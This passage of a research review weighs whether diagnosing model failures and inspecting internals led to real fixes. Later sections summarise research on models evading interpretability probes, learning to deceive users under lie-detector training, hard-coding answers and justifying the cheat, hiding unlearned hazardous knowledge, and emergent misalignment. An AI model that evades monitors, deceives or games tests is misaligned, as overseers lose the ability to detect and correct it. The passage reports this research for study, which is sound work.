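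The researchers warned against just deleting the easy examples. If a developer removes every contradiction example that contains "no", the word becomes a clue for the other two answers. They suggested balancing the clues across the answers and giving workers better instructions.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied shortcuts that involve both sentences. The broadest is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. The paper introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs, half of which the shortcuts get wrong. BERT, a leading model at the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI. But it labelled "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge", and it got 0% of such pairs right.

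With 30,000 HANS-like examples added to its training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MultiNLI. The results were more mixed when the added examples left out some sentence types. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the passives it had seen, most of which didn't entail the hypothesis.

BERT trained in the ordinary way still has the fault. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the smaller version of BERT reaches 9.5% accuracy on the pairs where word overlap misleads. Accuracy rose to 54.3% when the model was trained to rely less on shortcuts that the paper's method had found automatically, though results varied widely between runs.

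Other models improved without any such fix. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI. The larger BERT scored about 71% on HANS. RoBERTa is a similar model pretrained on about ten times as much text, and a version with about a third as many parameters as the larger BERT scored 74%. Tu's team found that the better models learned more from the few counterexamples already in MultiNLI.

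In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (2022), Si, Gan and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in the prompt, and it scored almost as well on HANS (about 75%) as on MultiNLI (about 78%). It had never been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so it had little chance to learn that dataset's shortcuts. This fits McCoy and colleagues' diagnosis that the training set was mostly to blame. But developers moved from fine-tuning to prompting mainly because it was convenient, and HANS probably had little influence on that choice.

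Large language models use other shortcuts. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that models tend to judge a hypothesis as entailed if they have memorized it from their training data, regardless of the premise. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B did best on metaphor datasets with high word overlap, although those datasets may differ in other ways.

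### Texture in image models

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When an answer matched either the shape or the surface, it matched the shape 96% of the time for people and 22% of the time for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

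Training ResNet-50 on copies of the ImageNet photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was, raised its share of shape choices to 81%. Training only on these repainted pictures cut its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. But a model trained on both kinds and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%, slightly better than the original.

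Repainted pictures never became a standard part of training. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that their model, ViT-22B, chose the shape 87% of the time. It had roughly 900 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, but it was also a transformer and had trained on about 4 billion pictures instead of 1.3 million, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these changes mattered. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had already found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that distorting colours and blurring pictures during training reduced the bias considerably without making the model larger.

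Models that combine vision and language still rely less on shape than people do. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, varied the share of shape choices between 49% and 72% by rewording only the prompt.

The diagnosis may also need revising. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture and colour from pictures one at a time and concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. Pictures that force a choice between overall shape and texture can't reveal this. Yet the repainting worked, so a diagnosis can lead to a good fix even when it is partly wrong.

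### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. In one winning task, the model must end a famous quotation with the wrong word, but larger models are more likely to recite the original. In another, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was wise. The wise bets win in all the worked examples, so the model learns to look at the outcome. The test question then describes a foolish bet that paid off.

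McKenzie's team identified four causes:

- a preference for memorised text over instructions
- imitation of bad reasoning in the training data
- an easier task hidden inside the real one
- worked examples that are correct but misleading

They recommended more careful thought about training data and objectives.

A reply appeared before that paper because the contest results were already public. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. The largest had used five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As models grew, performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. They suggested that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do the easier hidden task, while the largest can ignore it and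 do the real one. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect.

This is the best evidence among these histories that scale helped. The PaLM models shared a method and differed mainly in size, and Google had finished training them before the contest opened, so the contest couldn't have influenced them. But Wei's team found that a worked example or written reasoning helped further.

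A version of the same problem has since appeared in written reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. One task is to say how many fruits someone has, given that they have an apple and an orange, with an irrelevant probability added to the question. Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned longer. OpenAI's models resisted the distraction better but tended to apply familiar solutions to problems that only looked familiar.

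### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed that a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that gave a description before a name, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". GPT-3 got 96.7% of questions right when they followed the same order, but about 0% when they reversed it.

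Real facts showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The curse affected every model size tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Rewording the facts and adding other facts in both orders didn't help, so the paper offered no fix. A model can easily reverse a fact, however, if it is in the prompt.

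A likely cause is that training a model to predict B after A changes what it does when it sees A, but doesn't train it to produce A when it sees B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues addressed this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The models did far better on reversal questions. Models can also reverse facts stated in the prompt, so in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues had a model read the training documents and write out what followed from them, including reversals. Adding the results to the training data also helped.

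Both methods change the data, and neither needs a larger model. Ordinary training doesn't seem to fix the problem. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lines of well-known Chinese poems. It gave the next line correctly 83% of the time and the previous line 34% of the time. Their own model, which had only 8 billion parameters but was trained to fill in missing words in any order, did better than GPT-4o on previous lines and worse on next lines.

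A current assistant can often get around the reversal curse by searching the web, or by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's parents. The famous examples are now a weak test because many web pages about the curse give the answers.

### Letters and long multiplication

Around 2024, chatbots were known for failing to count the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation, that the model receives the word as one to three tokens and never sees the separate letters, is incomplete. Edman, Schmid and Fraser found in *CUTE* (2024) that most models can spell their tokens but fail to use the spelling when they manipulate text. Tairan Fu and colleagues, in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), found that models recognised letters but miscounted them, especially in words where letters repeat.

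If tokens cause the failure, one fix is to train on bytes (roughly, single characters) instead. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues at Meta did this in *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024). Their model scored 54.1% on the CUTE tests, against 27.5% for a token-based model trained on the same amount of data. Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much data, scored 20.0%, so more data alone wasn't solving the problem.

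Developers mostly kept tokens and solved the problem with reasoning and tools. A model that reasons before answering can write out s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y and count the letters as it goes, and a model with tools can run a line of code to count them. Xu and Ma (*LLM The Genius Paradox*, 2024) compared several remedies for word-counting mistakes and found reasoning the most reliable.

Long multiplication has a similar history. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers, 4% with four-digit numbers and 0% with five-digit numbers. They argued that models match pieces of calculations they have seen before, and that small errors build up over many steps. They suggested adding separate planning modules or letting a model refine its answer repeatedly.

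Reasoning models do something close to the second suggestion. In a test that the computer scientist Yuntian Deng posted in September 2024, OpenAI's o1 handled numbers of up to about nine digits, while GPT-4o did poorly beyond four. Giving a model a calculator removes the limit.

Targeted training also works, even on tiny models. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small on written-out multiplications and gradually deleted the steps. It learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, with up to 99% accuracy. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues examined a small model trained this way and found that it stored intermediate products and retrieved them later. Ordinary training didn't teach this, and gave less than 1% accuracy on four-digit numbers, even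 with 12 layers. When they added a training signal that rewarded keeping a running sum, a two-layer model reached 99%.

Here the explanation clearly led to a fix that adding layers had not provided. People may not have needed the fix, though, since by then deployed models could write out their steps or use a calculator.

### Three readings of the record

| Failure | Fix the analysts proposed | What mostly reduced it | What remains |
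|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts in sentence inference | Balanced clues and added counterexamples | More pretraining text, and prompting instead of fine-tuning | Reliance on remembered facts |
| Texture bias | Repainted pictures | More data, more parameters and a new architecture, all at once | A gap with people, and doubts about the diagnosis |
| Tasks that worsened with size | Better training data and objectives | Size, then worked examples and reasoning | Tasks that worsen with longer reasoning |
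| Reversal curse | None at first | Reversed or expanded training data, in experiments | Facts that ordinary training presents in one order |
| Letter counting | Training on bytes | Reasoning and tools | Probably, some answers given without reasoning |
| Long multiplication | Planning modules or repeated refinement | Reasoning and tools | Probably, very long numbers without tools |

One reading is that the analysis was unnecessary. This fits the six contest tasks that PaLM recovered on, because the models had finished training before anyone submitted the tasks. It also fits letter counting fairly well, because OpenAI developed reasoning models to solve hard problems in general and would surely have done so even if nobody had asked models to count the r's in "strawberry". Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" predicts outcomes like these.

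The reversal curse is an exception, because people who had thought about its cause made the improvements. For sentence inference, the fix might have been useful if BERT had remained the best model. A company that needed a reliable inference model in 2019 could have added the counterexamples that week instead of waiting for a better model.

A more favourable reading is that analysis supplied the tests that showed later developers whether they had made progress. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, and its 0% on a whole class of sentences came to light only after somebody guessed the shortcut and wrote sentences to expose it. Researchers still use this work. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to look for blind spots in Llama-2-7B. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, checks how well a rule based only on word overlap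 does. The rule scored 57% before the examples were filtered and 40% on the hard set that was kept, where chance is about 33%. Geirhos also joined the ViT-22B team, which used his pictures to test its model.

But developers can measure a failure without aiming to fix it. ViT-22B's developers tested it for texture bias, but the published accounts don't show that they chose its size, data or design to reduce that bias. Some of these tests also needed little understanding of why models fail, since anyone can ask a chatbot to count letters.

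A third reading is that the failures persist in harder forms. Newer models tend to pass the old tests, but the underlying weakness turns up elsewhere. Models that no longer confuse the judge with the lawyer may still rely on a remembered fact over the premise, and models that ignore a misleading example may still reason their way to a wrong answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that language models, like the crowd workers, leave clues to the label in the hypotheses they write, so the original problem could return through synthetic training data.

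It is easy to apply this reading too broadly, because any two mistakes look alike if we describe them vaguely enough, and "relies on a misleading clue" describes most mistakes. The link is strongest when the failures share a cause, as with the clues in written hypotheses. It is weaker for long reasoning, where nobody has shown that the distraction has the same cause as the contest failures.

### Does scale leave some failures in place?

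Orgad and colleagues expect some failures to persist or worsen with scale, including hallucination (fabricated information), bias, catastrophic forgetting and adversarial weakness. They infer that these failures are fundamental to how developers now build models. The evidence differs for each of the four.

Hallucination has persisted, but its rate doesn't simply follow model size. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI then blamed tests that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know". On one set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong on 75%. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half and was wrong on 26%, although it also got slightly fewer right. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, which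 suggests a change in training rather than more knowledge.

Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond the Imitation Game* that social bias typically grew with model size when a question was ambiguous, but that prompting could reduce it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that models with at least 22 billion parameters could reduce their bias when asked to. So larger models may be more biased by default but also easier to correct with instructions.

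Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model trains on something new. Studies conflict on whether larger models forget less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022) that larger pretrained image models forgot less. Luo, Yang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023) that language models forgot more as their size increased from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, a small range by current standards.

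The claim holds up best for adversarial weakness, meaning failure on inputs designed to cause it. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe and colleagues, 2024) found little or no benefit from size alone, though larger models gained more from training on attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting the attack to each one, with success rates above 90% for most of them.

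Hallucination and adversarial weakness can fairly be said to persist, but they worsen only in some settings. This doesn't show that interpretability is needed to explain or fix them. Training on attacks can improve a model even if nobody knows why the attacks work, and OpenAI explained hallucination by studying how tests are scored, without looking inside a model.

### Why "fixed by scale" is often loose

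Few of these improvements came from scale alone, though PaLM's recovery on the contest tasks comes close. ViT-22B changed the architecture as well as the scale. Reasoning and tools are new methods, even if developers later put far more computation into them.

OpenAI's models improved substantially while their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, barely changed. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move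 to reasoning models. OpenAI's models learned to count letters and multiply long numbers during that period, so better pretraining was probably not the main reason.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. Pretraining may therefore play a larger part in removing failures from now on, though a lower loss can come from more computation, better data or a better method. The measurements come from a small set of OpenAI's own code, so they may not reflect other kinds of text.

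Anthropic's account is similar. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains in AI capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

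Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure algorithmic progress from outside the companies. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score $C$ for each model and related it to the training computation $F$:

$$C = k\log F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much extra computation helps, and $b$ is the quality of the training method. The estimate of $k$, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, since models within a family differ in computation but share a method. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

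Capability scores at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods would account for roughly half of the growth. But the estimate is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family $k$ comes from, the plausible range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving each year, and methods could account for about a fifth to nine-tenths of the growth.

The effects of methods and scale may not be fully separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. If a failure disappears when a developer uses such a method in a huge run, both the method and the size were necessary, so the fix can't be credited to either alone.

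None of these figures measures how much of the progress came from analysis. Ho and colleagues' $b$ covers everything that isn't computation, including better data. Anthropic has not published how much each technique contributed to its models, as 自由時報 notes. Position interpolation came from a diagnosis, and Alibaba's attention gate came mainly from a search, but both count equally as algorithmic progress.

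## Experiments that repair a model through its internals

Researchers can test what knowledge of a model's internals adds by running controlled experiments in which they try to change the same behaviour with and without that knowledge. Most of these experiments so far involve changes that are easy to measure, such as making a model state a false fact. Only a few involve repairing a fault that a developer would care about.

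### Where a model keeps a fact and where to change it

If researchers can find the part of a model that holds a fact, it seems obvious that they should edit that part to change the fact. Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the part in three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activity. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
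2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded activity at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" recovers, that spot carried information about the fact.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

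If restoring one spot brings "Seattle" back to 46%, its tracing effect is about a half.

On average, tracing pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. Meng's team therefore built an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one of those blocks. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that you can work out where to edit a fact by finding where the model stores it.

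Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried the edits at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured whether an edit worked better when tracing had placed the fact near the edited layer. At layer 6, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), although it should have been positive if location mattered. At most other layers it was close to zero.

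The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This is partly because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Editing one fixed early or middle layer always worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

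Tracing can correctly locate a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it. Each layer adds its contribution to a running list of numbers, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers add. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 points in favour of "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that adds 20 points for "Sweden" will make the model answer "Sweden", even if layer 6 held nothing about Madrid before the edit. This is a simplification, because what later layers add depends partly on what earlier ones added, and Hase and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

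More recent evidence suggests that a fact rarely has a single location in a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that models recall facts along several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Some neurons also serve several facts. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts asking who wrote the fourth Gospel and for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so changing it to correct one fact might damage the other.

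Tracing helped in the design of ROME. It had found strong effects at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. But tracing didn't help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering changes a model's activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. The team included Potts, who defends interpretability against its critics.

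They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, work each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. For each concept, they chose the steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

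They also measured how well most methods detected a concept in a text. The detection score below is the chance that a method rates a text with the concept higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to both detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
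| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won easily. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for sparse autoencoders stayed at about 0.16.

The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was one of the worst methods for steering. A probe learns whatever direction best separates two sets of texts, and the model may not use that direction when it generates text. Using labelled examples to choose sparse autoencoder features also greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

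The comparison is well designed, with strong baselines and a held-out test, but the task suits prompting. Developers train these models to follow prompts, and mentioning a bridge is an easy request. Steering may be more useful when a model ignores its instructions or when a user tries to override them.

The sparse autoencoders also had poor labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of the larger Gemma-2 model by matching them to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. For several of the Stack Exchange forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, including at a layer they had not used to develop the method. The features still did worse than prompting.

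Better labels probably explain part of the earlier failure, but the comparison with LoRA favors the features. The LoRA score came from the original set of concepts, and the new concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels.

### Errors that a probe can detect but steering can't fix

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared methods for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. The team hoped that sparse autoencoder features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests, because a feature might capture harmfulness itself rather than quirks of the training examples.

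The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single feature could not even fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, so the autoencoder had probably discarded useful information. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

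The test used a strong baseline and the right kind of held-out data, and it contributed to the team's later change of strategy. But the winning probe also uses the model's internals, so the result is evidence against one interpretability tool and in favour of a simpler one. The one practical use of the features was to expose misleading patterns in the team's dataset, which the team then cleaned.

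In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to fix problems in medical triage as well as detect them. They gave models 400 patient messages or descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144. Yet a probe on its internal activity separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, on the same scale as the detection scores above.

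They then tried four ways of using a model's internals to correct the errors. The first used Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The other three used Qwen. The table shows the main result for each.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
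| Shifting activity at layer 22 towards that of correct cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last method did clearly more good than harm, and it left 76% of the errors uncorrected. The Steerling result was no better than chance, since switching off random concepts corrected 26 of the 85. The best setting for the hazard concepts also switched them off, though the theory behind the method would suggest the opposite.

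Basu and colleagues conclude that the model's internals contain far more knowledge than its outputs reflect, and that steering at this level may be fundamentally limited. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it looks. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician or a patient wrote the text would score about 0.83. The real probe scored much higher, but part of its score may reflect writing style rather than medical knowledge.

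The sparse autoencoder was also a poor one. The team trained it on only the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active on each token, compared with about 10 in the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used. The best result, by contrast, may be too favorable, because the team tested the steering direction on the same cases they used to calculate it. At a lower steering strength, a random direction corrected seven errors and the calculated one corrected five.

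Still, the study is good reason not to assume that an error is easy to correct just because a probe can detect it. A developer with a probe this accurate might do better to leave the model unchanged and use the probe to alert a nurse.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

The best positive result comes from changing a model's internals while it is still learning. Betley, Tan and colleagues had found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, without telling the user, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method has four steps:

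1. Find the directions in the model's internal activity that fine-tuning affects most, using either a sparse autoencoder or a statistical summary of the changes.
2. Read the texts that activate each direction most, and select directions that represent unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, but remove the selected directions from its activity at every step.
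4. Stop removing them, and use the model normally.

For a direction $\hat v$ of length one, removal means replacing the activity $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat v$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). As long as the first number is kept at zero, the model can't reduce its training error by using that direction. It has to learn to write insecure code in some other way, ideally without becoming malicious in general.

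The method cut malicious answers about tenfold, and the models still learned the coding task. The researchers did not need examples of the malicious answers to find the directions, so the questions were a fair held-out test. Removing random directions reduced malicious answers less, which suggests that reading the texts helped. Persona vectors, Anthropic's directions for traits such as flattery, can also influence what a model learns during training.

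The obvious alternative is to change the training data. Casademunt's team designed their method for cases where that isn't practical, but it might have been practical here. Betley's team had found that models did not become malicious if the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class. A developer could get the idea for such a change from the model's behaviour alone. Casademunt's team also knew which side effect they were trying to prevent. It would be harder to decide which directions to remove if the side effect were unknown.

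### Rewarding a model for its internal state

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses this method to reduce hallucination. Checking every claim against reliable sources is slow, but a probe can quickly estimate whether a claim is doubtful. When the system flags a claim, the model can retract it and admit uncertainty, or correct it. Separate probes reward good retractions and good corrections.

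After 360 training steps, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but some of that reduction came from generating 32 candidates and using the probes to choose the best. The original model roughly matched part of the reduction without extra training when the monitoring system flagged doubtful claims and had it address them as it wrote. This is evidence that the internal signal is useful, but weaker evidence that a developer needs to train on it.

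Training on an internal signal can also backfire, because the model may learn to change the probe's reading without changing its behaviour. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can do the same harmful thing with very different internal activity. They searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its internal activity looked harmless. Against some probes, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the attacks still succeeded.

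Ordinary training can have a result similar to that of the deliberate attacks by Bailey's team. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a probe to help decide which answers to reward. Under some conditions, the trained models deceived users more than 85% of the time and avoided detection. Models became honest instead if the detector was accurate enough, or if a strong enough penalty kept them close to the original model.

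*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to coding tasks on which models could cheat by hard-coding the expected answers. Some models learned to add a justification for the cheating, after which the probe no longer reacted to it. In others, the internal activity drifted during training until the probe stopped working, even without a penalty for triggering it. As in the earlier study, strong penalties could produce honest models.

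Goodfire reduced the risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text. The model in training can't lower its score by rearranging its own activity, because the probes don't measure that activity. The model could still learn to write false claims in a style that leads the frozen copy to treat them as true, so a developer using this method needs a separate test of the claims' accuracy.

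### Single neurons as tools

Probes, sparse autoencoders and most steering directions require extra training or labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's own neurons could serve the same purposes without either. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed list of numbers to the running list, in proportion to how active it is, so that fixed list can be used directly as a steering direction. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons, based on the texts that activated each neuron and the words it made more likely.

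The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the model worked about as well as using trained methods. They are therefore a good option when labels are scarce, but matching other steering methods is a modest result because prompting beat every steering method tested in AxBench.

Studying neurons was more useful for judging other people's repairs. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although the models scored worse on a test of it, which is the usual measure of success. The hiding resembled a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour. This is one of the better examples of analysis showing which fixes to avoid.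 Such a finding could stop a company from releasing a model whose dangerous knowledge a user could recover.

The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but researchers had planted some of those behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give a reason for caution about such tests. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, four interpretability tools varied greatly in how well they revealed the quirks. Quirks mixed into a model's original post-training data were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards, and quirks learned by copying another model's answers were generally much harder to find.

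The same doubt applies to concept ablation fine-tuning, because a fault produced by training only on insecure code may leave clearer directions in a model than one that arose from millions of varied examples.

### When a mechanism gives a handle

Understanding a mechanism accurately helps researchers repair a model only if later layers use the part they change and no other path makes up for the change. Researchers can't infer either condition from a high detection score. In preliminary work reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a feature's connections to later parts of the model predicted whether it would steer behaviour. Developers could check those connections before spending time on a feature that detects a behaviour but can't steer it.

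Researchers who adjust a feature also need to know what else depends on it, and they may not be able to infer this from its name. In 2024 Anthropic found that adjusting features apparently related to gender bias could also change a model's age bias considerably. Adjusting a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of social bias without obvious harm to the abilities tested. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by measuring biases they had not set out to change.

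The timing of a change may also matter. Steering puts a trained model into a state that never occurred in training, which often damages its other abilities. If developers instead block a concept during fine-tuning, the model can adjust to the concept's absence as it learns. This may be why Casademunt's team got a large improvement with little damage while the triage team did not. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

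Even a reliable way to control a model's behaviour through its internals is of little value if a developer can get the same result with a prompt. For most everyday behaviour, prompting takes less effort and works better. Internal methods are more useful when a developer can't describe the fault in a prompt, lacks the data to train it away or suspects that a repair has only hidden it. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

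## Experiments that change training data on the strength of an explanation

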